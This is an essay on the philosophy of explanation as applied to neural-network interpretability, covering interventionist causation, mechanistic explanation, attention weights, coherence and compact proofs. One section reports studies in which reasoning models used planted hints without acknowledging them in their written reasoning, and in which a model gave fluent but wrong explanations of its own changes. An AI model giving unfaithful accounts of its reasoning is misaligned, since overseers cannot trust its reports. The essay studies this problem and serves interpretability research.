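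Earlier philosophers had more trouble with such cases. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Nobody can move continental plates, so it was unclear how, on this view, friction between them could have caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price replied that the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full size. To know that a model resembles the plates in the right way, we'd already have to know that the same causes operate in both.

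A remaining question is how possible an intervention has to be. We could imagine X with a new value and not ask how it got there. Or we could require the intervention to be possible in some sense, which the encyclopedia suggests should mean that we have a coherent description of it and a theory we can use to work out what would follow. Moving the moon easily meets this requirement. So does ablating a unit in a model that we can reach only through a company's chat service, although we can't do it ourselves.

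Scientists sometimes accept an explanation without intervening on what it cites. Aizawa's *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies* describes how Horace Barlow explained why a grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. In 1953 Barlow reported that certain cells in a frog's retina fired more when light fell on the centre of their receptive field and less when it fell on the surrounding area. He inferred that such cells were responsible for the effect, since light from a bright background would inhibit them. He never silenced the cells in an animal looking at grey squares. His evidence was that the cells, together with what he already knew, would explain the effect well. His explanation still implied something about what would happen if somebody removed the inhibition, so it had the content Woodward asks for before anyone had tested it.

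### Parts and wholes

Some interventions seem impossible even to describe. The score of −2.0 is the sum of −3.0 from unit 41 and +1.0 from everything else, so nobody can change the score without changing at least one of those contributions. This makes it difficult to explain what a whole does by what its parts do.

The philosopher Carl Craver extended Woodward's ideas to parts and wholes in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A roundworm backs up when something touches its head, and many of its parts have nothing to do with this behavior. Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a way to find the parts that do. A neuron is relevant to the behavior if it is part of the worm, if some intervention on the neuron would change the behavior, and if some intervention on the behavior would change what the neuron does. The idea came from experiments in which neuroscientists destroy or stimulate a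 neuron and watch the animal, and from others in which they make the animal do something and record from the neuron.

Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that no experiment could intervene on the whole in the way Craver required. The worm's backing up consists of what its parts are doing, so anything that changes it also changes at least one part. The change in the part doesn't come about through the whole, because a whole doesn't cause its own parts to act. That breaks the condition against routes that bypass X, which here is the whole.

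In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied that experimenters don't really intervene on the whole. They tap the worm's head, which starts the process, and then see whether the worm backs up. The tap, the neuron's firing and the final movement are separate events, so ordinary interventions are possible. Craver and colleagues consider a neuron relevant if experiments give these results:

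- Tapping the head while inhibiting the neuron prevents or alters the movement.
- Stimulating the neuron makes the worm back up.
- When a tap makes the worm back up, the neuron fires.
- The neuron's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

Without the requirement about range, we could wrongly conclude that brushing the worm's head with a hair can kill a touch neuron. Brushing makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill it, but brushing can't stimulate it that much.

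On this revised view, a part is relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues say that passing the tests is sufficient for relevance but not necessary. Both kidneys normally help balance water and salts in the blood, but removing one may not disturb that balance, because the other compensates. A bicycle won't work without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that joins the pedals, but nobody can make the bicycle go by stimulating the bracket. They also regard successful manipulation as evidence of a mechanism, not as what constitutes one.

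Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (*Ergo*), argue that this reply gives up what made the original theory interesting. Craver wanted a relation between parts and wholes that was different from causation, but "causally between" is just causation. He also wanted to exclude irrelevant parts, which a merely sufficient test cannot do because a part that fails it might still be relevant.

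They also doubt that the new tests are sufficient. The list contains more experiments than it needs if "lying between" means only that one causal path runs from the input to the part and another from the part to the output. But if it means that influence travels from input to output through the part, a part can pass every test and still not lie between them. Their example is abstract, but the hotel classifier could contain a unit that responds to negation only in long reviews and affects the score only in short ones, where other words activate it. Ablating or stimulating the unit in short reviews would change the label, and recording from it in long reviews would show that it responds to negation, yet negation would never affect a label through it. Researchers could discover this by running all the experiments on the same reviews while blocking the other routes to the score.

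The bicycle bracket is another problem, because pedalling doesn't change it, so it isn't causally between pedalling and moving. If Craver and colleagues count it anyway because the bicycle couldn't move without it, they will struggle to exclude gravity.

Baumgartner and Casini base their preferred theory on the impossibility they had pointed out. Roughly, a part is relevant if it belongs to a smallest set of parts such that anything that changes the whole also changes at least one part in the set, however many further causes we consider. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a blog post, objects that a part and its whole overlap, so no cause can reach them by two separate paths. Baumgartner and Casini answer a similar objection by saying that the paths differ because the part and the whole aren't identical. This seems a weak sense of "separate", since changing unit 41's contribution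 changes the total by simple arithmetic.

Interpretability researchers can avoid much of this dispute. A review, an activation and a label are distinct, so a researcher can use ordinary interventions to test whether unit 41 helps turn a review into a label. The difficulty does arise for directions, which are combinations of neurons. Nobody can change the activation along a direction without changing some of those neurons, so it makes no sense to test whether the direction causes them to change.

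Biologists have also established what parts do without running the full set of matched experiments. Aizawa's other example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on nerve fibres, published in 1952. When they held a fibre's voltage at a chosen level, the early current flowed inward in a solution with sodium, outward in one without it, and inward again when the sodium was restored. They concluded that sodium ions were crossing the membrane, though they could not measure the flow of ions directly. Because they still intervened by changing the solution, the example counts against requiring an intervention on the part itself, but not against requiring one somewhere.

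### Can anyone intervene on attention?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) use Woodward's account to argue that attention weights can't causally explain what a language model does. An attention layer gives the words weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, then passes on the weighted average of the lists of numbers that represent the words. Researchers had often displayed these weights as a heat map over the text and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the output.

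Grimsley and colleagues discuss two studies from 2019 that cast doubt on this. Jain and Wallace found that they could sometimes scramble a trained model's attention weights without hurting its performance. They could also search for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave the same output. Serrano and Smith set many weights to zero, in some cases more than 90% of them, and the output often stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of the tasks were so easy that the models didn't need attention. They also found much less room for alternative weights when a whole model had to be able to learn them.

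Grimsley and colleagues think that these experiments point to a deeper problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an output causally, researchers must use surgical interventions to establish how it depends on the factors they cite.
2. An intervention is surgical only if it holds fixed every variable other than its target.
3. Nobody can do this with attention weights, because they are one part of a large system and depend on complex calculations in earlier layers.
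4. Attention weights therefore can't provide causal explanations, and researchers should look for non-causal ones.

Requiring actual experiments goes beyond Woodward's account, which requires only that the output would change in the right way under an intervention. Causal claims about attention might be hard to support if nobody could intervene on it, but they could still be true and explanatory.

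Woodward also doesn't require every other variable to be held fixed. Grimsley and colleagues illustrate their standard with a diagram in which D can influence H only through other variables. They conclude that surgical intervention on this relation isn't possible, since D can't change H while everything in between stays fixed. But Woodward explicitly allows the variables between a cause and its effect to change. By the stricter standard, tapping a worm's head couldn't count as a cause of its backing up, because the tap works through neurons. Holding the intermediate variables fixed makes sense only when we want to know whether D affects H directly.

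The attention weights' dependence on earlier layers doesn't prevent an intervention on them either. Suppose a simple classifier gives "not" and "clean" attention weights of 0.5 each and ignores the other words. If "not" has a value of −6 and "clean" a value of +2, the score is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 2 = −2.0. A researcher overwrites the weights with 0.1 and 0.9, and the score becomes −0.6 + 1.8 = +1.2. The earlier layers have already run, so their activations and the two values stay the same. The change in the score comes entirely from the weights, and the intervention meets all four of Woodward's conditions.

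Now suppose that the earlier layers have mixed information about "not" into the representation of "clean", so both words have a value of −2. Any weights that add up to 1 will then give a score of −2.0, so scrambling them doesn't change the score. The intervention still succeeds, and it shows that the division of attention between these two words makes no difference to this verdict. Grimsley and colleagues add that changing the weights doesn't produce smooth changes in a classifier's output, but Woodward's conditions don't require smooth changes, and a score can move gradually even when the label flips all at once.

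They also take Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism as support, since Wiegreffe and Pinter object to changing the attention weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. But the intervention is surgical because the rest is held fixed. The objection is better understood as raising a different question, about what a model would do if training had led it to produce other attention weights. Overwriting the weights in a finished model can't answer that question.

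Intervening on a single weight is difficult because the weights must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. Researchers can instead intervene on the whole set, or they can set one weight to zero and let the total fall below 1, though the second option may put the network in a state that it never reaches in normal use.

Grimsley and colleagues are right to distrust the heat maps, but the 2019 experiments are a better reason for this than their general argument. We can learn from interventions on attention that the weights often make little difference only if those interventions are surgical. The experiments are also compatible with causal explanations that cite other parts of the network, or that cite attention where changing it does change the output.

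Readers can also mistake the weights in a heat map for a measure of how much each word matters. When earlier layers have copied "not" into the representation of "clean", a map could highlight "clean" alone, although deleting "not" from the review would have changed the label. Testing whether a word matters requires changing the word, because an intervention on the weights tests only whether the weights matter.

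## Coherence and what it costs in prediction

An attention heat map that highlights "not" in "The room was not clean" looks right even before anyone has tested it by changing the weights, because it fits what readers already believe about negation. Under the coherence criterion, this fit counts in the explanation's favour. Philosophers have used "fit" in several senses, not all of which give us the same reason to believe an explanation.

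### From consistency to the feeling of understanding

The weakest requirement is consistency, meaning that an explanation contains no contradictions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats consistency as necessary for a good explanation, but it is far from enough. "Unit 41 detects negation, and the hotel has a roof" is consistent, although its two halves are unrelated.

An explanation unifies facts when it connects them. Philip Kitcher proposed in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) that scientists explain by reusing a few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. One of Newton's patterns is to add up the forces on a body, divide by its mass to get its acceleration, and work out its path. The same steps work for planets, cannonballs and tides. Kitcher counts an argument as explanatory if it belongs to the collection that yields the most conclusions from the fewest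 and strictest patterns.

This gives him an answer to the flagpole problem. We normally explain an object's size by how it came about, such as by saying that somebody cut the pole to 15 feet, and this pattern also works for objects that cast no shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without adding any conclusions, so the best collection leaves it out. Critics replied that this answer doesn't work in every case. With Newton's laws, we can calculate where Mars was last year from where it is now as easily as where it will be next year. Counting patterns doesn't tell us why only the earlier position explains the later one. Woodward's account does, since pushing Mars today would change its future positions but not its past ones.

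Paul Thagard's *Explanatory Coherence* (1989) is about how well individual claims fit together. In the version he used by 1992, his principles say roughly this:

- Coherence runs both ways, so if one claim coheres with another, the second coheres with the first.
- A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. These links get weaker as the explanation needs more hypotheses.
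- Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
- Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
- Contradictory claims conflict.
- Hypotheses that explain the same fact separately also conflict.
- We should accept a claim to the extent that it coheres with the others.

Thagard wrote a program, ECHO, that applies these principles by treating each claim as a unit in a small network. Claims that cohere raise each other's activation and claims that conflict lower it, until the values settle. Suppose we enter claims about the rewired hotel classifier, in which unit 41 has no influence on the score. The claim "Unit 41 causes the mistakes on negated praise" is linked to all the mistakes it would explain, but it conflicts with the observation that ablating the unit changes nothing. A researcher would drop the claim at once after seeing that result. ECHO may keep it, depending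 on how strong we make each link, because enough old mistakes could outweigh the ablation. ECHO does better if we also enter the claim about unit 12, which explains both the same mistakes and why ablating unit 41 had no effect.

None of this requires anyone to feel that they understand. Trout warned that this feeling can come entirely from biases, and the feeling doesn't reliably follow unification either. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, describe an experiment in which people had to explain why Lois painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug to the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, even though the second unifies more by connecting her behaviour with many other things she might do.

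### Coherence in bits

Wojtowicz and DeDeo show how to separate an explanation's success with single facts from its success in connecting them. If E is an explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the facts, then

log p(x₁, …, xₙ | E) = Σ log p(xᵢ | E) + log [ p(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / Π p(xᵢ | E) ]

The left side is the log-probability of all the facts together, given E. The first term on the right, descriptiveness, measures how well E predicts each fact on its own. The second, co-explanation, measures how much more probable E makes the whole combination than it would be if the facts were independent. With base-2 logarithms, the units are bits.

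Suppose the company retrains its hotel classifier from scratch, and the new version wrongly marks both "The stay could not have been better" and "The food was not bad" as negative. Explanation A is that the two mistakes have separate causes, each of which occurs independently in 80% of training runs. Explanation B is that half of all training runs produce a crude negation detector that causes both mistakes, and that neither mistake occurs without it.

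| | A: separate causes | B: shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each mistake | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of both mistakes | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Descriptiveness | −0.64 bits | −2 bits |
| Co-explanation | 0 bits | +1 bit |
| Total | −0.64 bits | −1 bit |

B is the more unified explanation, but what happened is less probable under it. If we thought A and B equally likely beforehand, we should now favour A by 0.64 to 0.5.

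A second training run could easily reverse this. If the next classifier makes neither mistake, that result has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under A and 0.5 under B. Over the two runs together, the probability is about 0.026 under A and 0.25 under B, so B is ahead by nearly ten to one. But a single classifier that makes one mistake without the other refutes B. Under A, this happens in 32% of runs, so if A is true, ten runs have a 98% chance of producing at least one such classifier.

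So B does somewhat worse on the first result because of its coherence, but coherence of this kind also predicts that the mistakes will come and go together. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that unifying theories are easier to test for this reason. With ten sentences, we can check 45 pairs of mistakes as well as the ten single ones.

We also shouldn't give coherence extra credit, because co-explanation is already part of the probability of the data. Someone who counts it twice gives B a score of −2 + 2 = 0 and prefers it to A after the first run. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think such errors help explain the appeal of conspiracy theories, which account for odd facts and connect everything through hidden causes. People who believe them may also give too little weight to simplicity, which in this framework is part of an explanation's prior probability. Conspiracy theories tend to accumulate hidden meetings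 and cover-ups as contrary evidence comes in.

How coherent an explanation looks also depends on which variables we use. In one medical example, an explanation connects a patient's temperature with their blood oxygen level. If doctors had always recorded temperature minus oxygen instead, the same explanation would be more descriptive and less co-explanatory, but the sum of the two would stay the same. Researchers make a similar change of variables when they describe a network by its directions instead of its neurons. This may make an explanation look more unified without improving its predictions.

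### A longer list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this decomposition as part of a framework for choosing between explanations of networks. They add several other virtues, by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data its author hadn't seen, so it is really a predictive test. Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that produces it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve

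log(probability of the data) − complexity

If an exception for hostels raises the log-probability by 5 bits but takes 30 bits to write down, adding it lowers the score by 25. Writing this as a formula lets us see when somebody has patched an explanation to save it. But the answer depends on how we measure complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say interpretability researchers haven't settled on a measure.

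The framework does explain what is wrong with a printout of every multiplication in the network, which satisfied Hempel's model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this printout the straightforward explanation. It is accurate, causal and falsifiable, and it would be hard to improve on if only prediction on the inputs we have mattered. But it treats each input separately and compresses nothing. It is also easy to vary, because a small change to one of its numbers usually makes no difference to performance.

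### Whether coherence is a sign of truth

If several witnesses independently tell stories that fit together, we tend to believe them. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherent stories are more likely to be true, other things being equal.

Imagine three independent sources, each of which reports a different claim. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Let x be the chance that a source reports its claim if the claim is false, divided by the chance that it does so if the claim is true. The probability that everything is true, given all three reports, is then

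a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here are two invented sets of claims with the same prior probability of being entirely true:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| Set T | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

If the sources are good, with x = 0.1, the reports raise the probability of S to 83% and of T to 92%. If the sources are poor, with x = 0.5, S reaches 35% and T 31%. A measure of coherence that depends only on how probable the various combinations of claims are gives the same ranking in both cases, so whichever of S and T it ranks higher, it will be wrong in one of them.

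Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion in *Against Coherence* (2005), even for sources that are independent and individually somewhat credible. The formula also shows why sources need some credibility. If they are as likely to report a falsehood as a truth, then x = 1 and the probability stays at 10% for both sets, however well the reports agree. Independence matters just as much, because three labels for unit 41 might agree only because the same language model wrote them all.

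These results rule out only a guarantee that holds for every set of claims and every kind of source, so coherence may still be good evidence in particular circumstances.

One such circumstance involves overfitting, the problem that Hitchcock and Sober raised about accommodated data. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that a unified theory often has fewer adjustable parameters than a collection of separate ones, so it is less likely to overfit. If a company explains 20 mistakes with 20 separate quirks, it could have fit any 20 mistakes, so the fit is weaker evidence than if a single negation detector explained them all.

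I think this is the best defence of coherence because it gives a reason to expect unified explanations to be accurate, not just a reason to like them.

But it works only where unifying the facts reduces the number of adjustable parts. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that this doesn't always happen, since an elaborate web of hidden causes can connect everything and still have many adjustable parts.

### Useful falsehoods

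Some philosophers think that falsehoods can make an explanation better. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that scientists understand gases partly through a model in which molecules have no size and don't attract each other. No such gas exists, but the model still shows how pressure depends on temperature and volume, for helium and carbon dioxide alike. Elgin therefore holds that an account can give understanding if its falsehoods don't matter for the purpose it serves, and if its parts support each other and fit what we already have reason to accept.

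The ideal gas law predicts pressure less accurately because it ignores the size and attraction of molecules. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, it gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres, while a standard correction for both gives about 22. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), thinks that scientists are often right to accept such a loss of accuracy. In her view, they are usually looking for causal patterns that people can grasp, and a more accurate description of one container might hide the pattern it shares with others.

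Michael Strevens interprets the same practice less radically. He thinks that when physicists set the size of molecules to zero, they are saying that size makes no difference to what they want to explain. That claim can be true, so on his view the explanation doesn't depend on a falsehood. The disagreement is hard to settle for gases, but both sides need a way to tell a harmless simplification from a mistake. With a small neural network, we can measure how much predictive accuracy a simplification loses.

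### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the attention head gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copies whatever it attends to. The explanation leaves out the order of the numbers, which affects the networks slightly. Removing the effect of order on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so this simplification was harmless.

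They then used the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program calculates this minimum from the network's weights. It can do this without an explanation by running all 16.8 million possible inputs. With an explanation, it can group inputs and check only the worst case in each group, but it must also assume the worst about any part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

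| Proof | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use what each path does | 2 million | 70.2% |

A good explanation should allow a short proof with a guarantee close to the model's true accuracy. The program doesn't assume that the explanation is correct, so a bad explanation makes the guarantee weaker but not false. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee was tighter for networks in which attention really did depend almost entirely on the size of the number, even when the proofs were equally long. This difference directly measures how much the guarantee loosens when a simplification is less accurate.

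But the score also depends on how clever the proof is. Without one algebraic trick for combining error terms, the guarantee for the same networks fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, with a proof of about the same length. And if researchers can't explain why small errors in different parts of a network don't add up, they have to assume that they do, which can make the guarantee useless even when the real errors are tiny. A short, tight proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a long or loose one is only weak evidence against it. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

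### Two accounts of the same networks

Compact proofs have helped with a real disagreement. Researchers had trained small networks to combine shuffles of five cards. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The set of all these shuffles, combined in this way, is called the symmetric group S₅.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle, which the networks convert into an answer.

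Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron responds to cosets, which are sets of shuffles that share a property, such as putting the same card in the same place. In their simplest example, the property is whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of two-card swaps. One neuron receives +1 if the first shuffle is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse for the second shuffle. If both are even or both odd, the inputs cancel. If the first is even and the second odd, they add up to 2 and the neuron activates, which shows that the combined shuffle is odd. If the first is odd and the second even, the total is −2, which the network replaces with zero, so it needs another neuron for that case. Other neurons do something similar for the position of a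 card, and together the neurons identify the answer.

Both accounts were internally consistent and fitted a good deal of evidence. Stander and colleagues had also run causal experiments, yet they said that working out why the two interpretations differed took extensive effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the proposed mechanisms mutually inconsistent and use the case to argue that researchers need better grounds for choosing between explanations.

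In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. In the main case, the network has learned five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each shuffle moves the arrows into each other's places. If a neuron's input depends on where a shuffle sends one of these arrows, that input can take only five values, one for each coset. The researchers who looked at the matrices and those who looked at the neurons' values had each found part of the algorithm, and they seem to have disagreed largely because each side treated its part as the whole.

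Wu and colleagues turned the new, more unified account into a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input. For 45% of the networks trained on S₅, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, though that doesn't show that nobody could. The other 55% of networks may work somewhat differently or may just be harder to prove things about. The researchers looked for the arrows because they wanted to reconcile two accounts, and the proofs gave them a reason to believe the result that didn't depend on how well it fitted together.

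### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can produce a coherent explanation of almost anything, including their own answers. Researchers can test whether a model's explanations of its answers are faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the explanation mentions the hint when the model has used it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning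 that mentioned it, so the models hadn't left it out for lack of room.

This is an intervention test on the input, and it can reveal problems in an explanation that no reader would question. But a model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else it did. The models could also easily use the hints without writing about them, so the results may not apply to problems that a model can solve only by working through them in writing. Both models are also old, so the percentages may be quite different for newer ones.

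Models can also give coherent but false explanations of other things. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 try to improve two kinds of system. In each round, the model looked at measurements, proposed an explanation of what was holding the system back, and chose a change. In one task, it tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them, with only rough measurements of what the processor was doing. In the other, it adjusted the training of a small image classifier and could see the errors directly.

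| | Change improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 72% | 41% |
| Training a classifier | 60% | 90% |

With one program, the model proposed a change meant to reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the classifier task, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix raised the error on held-out images from 0.77 to 1.17.

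Chacón Sartori concludes that coherence can hide two opposite failures, and that the relationship between coherence and grounding, meaning agreement with the measurements, reverses between the tasks. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second goes too far because he never measured coherence. He assumed it was constant because the model had to present its reasoning in a fixed format, so his results can't show how it varies with grounding. The two tasks also differed in ways other than how much the model could observe, such as the number of changes it could choose from. In side experiments that varied how much of the earlier feedback the model saw, the average success rate for its changes never rose above about 33%, so the 72% figure may depend heavily on the setup.

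The cache example doesn't depend on any of those averages. The explanation was wrong even though it used the right vocabulary, agreed with what programmers generally believe about slow code, and came with a change that worked. Somebody had to look at the cache misses to find the error.

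## Functional explanations

Programmers can measure cache misses, so one measurement could refute the explanation based on them. Many explanations are much less specific. For example, a doctor can use the fact that the heart pumps blood to explain why someone with a failing heart gets tired, without knowing how heart muscle contracts. Philosophers call such explanations functional, but they use the word for several kinds of explanation that lead to different predictions.

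### Capacities, computations and purposes

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins described a method called functional analysis. It explains a complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing how they combine, much as an assembly line can build a car although no worker on it can. Someone might analyse the hotel classifier's capacity to judge reviews into four steps:

1. Give each word a value, such as +2 for "clean" and −2 for "dirty".
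2. Find the words that a negation applies to.
3. Reverse the values of those words.
4. Add up the values.

This analysis mainly predicts how the classifier will fail. If only the second step breaks down, the classifier should still label "The room was clean" correctly, but label "not clean" as praise and "not dirty" as a complaint.

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr argued that we should study a system at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. A cash register, for example, adds prices because shoppers expect that buying nothing will cost nothing, that the order of the goods won't matter, and that two piles will cost the same whether they are paid for separately or together. Knowing that the register adds lets us predict the total on any working register, whether it has gears or chips inside,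 but not how long it will take or what it will do when a part breaks. Cummins's kind of analysis usually belongs to Marr's middle level.

At Marr's top level, we might say that the hotel classifier estimates how likely a guest is to be unhappy, because training rewards good estimates. If 70% of the training reviews that contain "cheap" are complaints, a review with no other clues should get a score that corresponds to about 70%. If the company retrains the classifier on hostel reviews, where guests use "cheap" as praise, the same review should get a lower score.

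An explanation by purpose can be a claim about history or about a goal. "The classifier tracks negation in order to tell complaints from praise" may mean that training strengthened unit 41 because tracking negation reduced errors. We would then expect no such unit in a classifier that had never seen a negation. The sentence may also mean that the classifier has a goal, in which case it should try another method when something blocks the usual one. The hotel classifier just makes more mistakes after someone ablates the unit, but a language model that can run commands and edit files might try another method.

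### The mechanists' argument

Mechanists are philosophers who hold that we explain how a system works by describing the parts that produce its behaviour and how they are organised. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* starts with models that predict well without describing these parts. Ptolemy's circles upon circles predicted where the planets would be but did not explain why they move. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse fit many kinds of neuron in many species, but Hodgkin and Huxley denied that the equations explained it.

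Craver developed the argument in two papers of 2011, one with David Kaplan and one with Gualtiero Piccinini. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Describing what a system does doesn't explain how it does it.
2. Many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, so a model that reproduces the behaviour shows only how the system might work.
3. To show how the system does work, at least some of the model's variables must correspond to real parts or activities, and the relations between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts.
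4. A functional analysis that meets this condition is a partial description of a mechanism. One that fails it is a redescription or a guess.
5. Functional analyses therefore explain how a system works only as sketches of mechanisms, with gaps for later research to fill.

*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) illustrates the first premise with the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". Siegel and Craver think it is no better to say that the hippocampus encodes memories because it has the function of encoding memories. For the second premise, Craver points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people don't multiply that way.

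Kaplan and Craver call the condition in the third premise the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. Siegel and Craver say that a model needs to reveal only some of the mechanism's details, and that adding details doesn't automatically make the model explain more.

The requirement also applies only when we ask how something works. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the ideal gas law helps explain the pop, because heating the gas was a cause of it and the law relates temperature to volume. But the law can't explain why gases obey it. Natural selection may explain why we have kidneys that regulate the blood, but only the kidneys' parts explain how the blood is regulated. Mechanists can therefore accept a purpose as an explanation when it is shorthand for a causal history.

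A sketch can mislead when a word stands in for an activity nobody has identified. Craver lists "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit" among the words often used this way. They do no harm as placeholders, but people may forget that they are placeholders. This could easily happen with a claim such as "Unit 41 represents negation".

Craver defends the demand for mechanisms on the practical grounds that someone who knows why a regularity holds can tell when it will stop holding. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to push from the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap no longer mattered, those three kept pushing from the farther end. Craver takes this as a sign that they had learned a rule without understanding the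 trap. But the rule still got them the peanut, so they had little reason to drop it.

An example from AI supports him better. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how OpenAI's image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't led anyone to expect this. Highlighting the label would show what had influenced the model, but not why the label had more influence than the apple. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made it easy to see why the label worked and to expect that other labels would work on other objects. The explanation is still a sketch, since it doesn't show how the network reads the letters.

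### Whether functional accounts can stand alone

Daniel Weiskopf, replying to the mechanists in 2011, agrees that an explanation must do more than redescribe behaviour and should show what would happen if things were different. But he denies that every step in a good psychological model has to match a part of the brain. Modellers often abstract a function from a system in which no single part performs it, and he thinks such models can still meet the usual standards for a good explanation. Lawrence Shapiro also defends functional explanations as independent of mechanistic ones, without relying on the familiar argument that many kinds of hardware could carry out the same function.

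Saul Sternberg's memory experiments from the 1960s show what such an account can achieve. He showed people up to six digits and then asked whether a test digit had been among them. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with each remembered digit in turn and continue to the end of the list even after finding a match. If they had stopped at the match, they would have searched about half the list on average before saying yes, and each extra digit would have added only about 19 milliseconds to those response times.

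Sternberg had ruled out a plausible account of the steps without recording from any neurons, which supports Weiskopf and Shapiro. But James Townsend later showed that people could produce the same response times by comparing all the digits at once, if each comparison got slower as the list grew, which illustrates the mechanists' second premise.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call Sternberg's account, since mechanists can treat it as a sketch that is correct but incomplete. The substantive disagreement is about whether each step needs its own part. Neural networks spread their tasks over many shared neurons, so requiring each step to match a single neuron would rule out most good explanations. Kästner and Crook avoid this problem by counting circuits and distributed patterns as components. If a direction in the activations can be a part, Weiskopf's abstract functions may have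 parts after all.

### Predicting errors from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) is a good example of a functional account that predicts. Thomas McCoy and colleagues started from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next token in internet text. They argued that a model trained this way should do better when its task is common in that text and when the input and the correct answer are probable pieces of text. This should hold even for tasks in which probability is irrelevant to the right answer.

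"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "clean" becomes "pyrna". The correct method is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

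Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

odds of the right word = odds from the letters × odds from how common the words are

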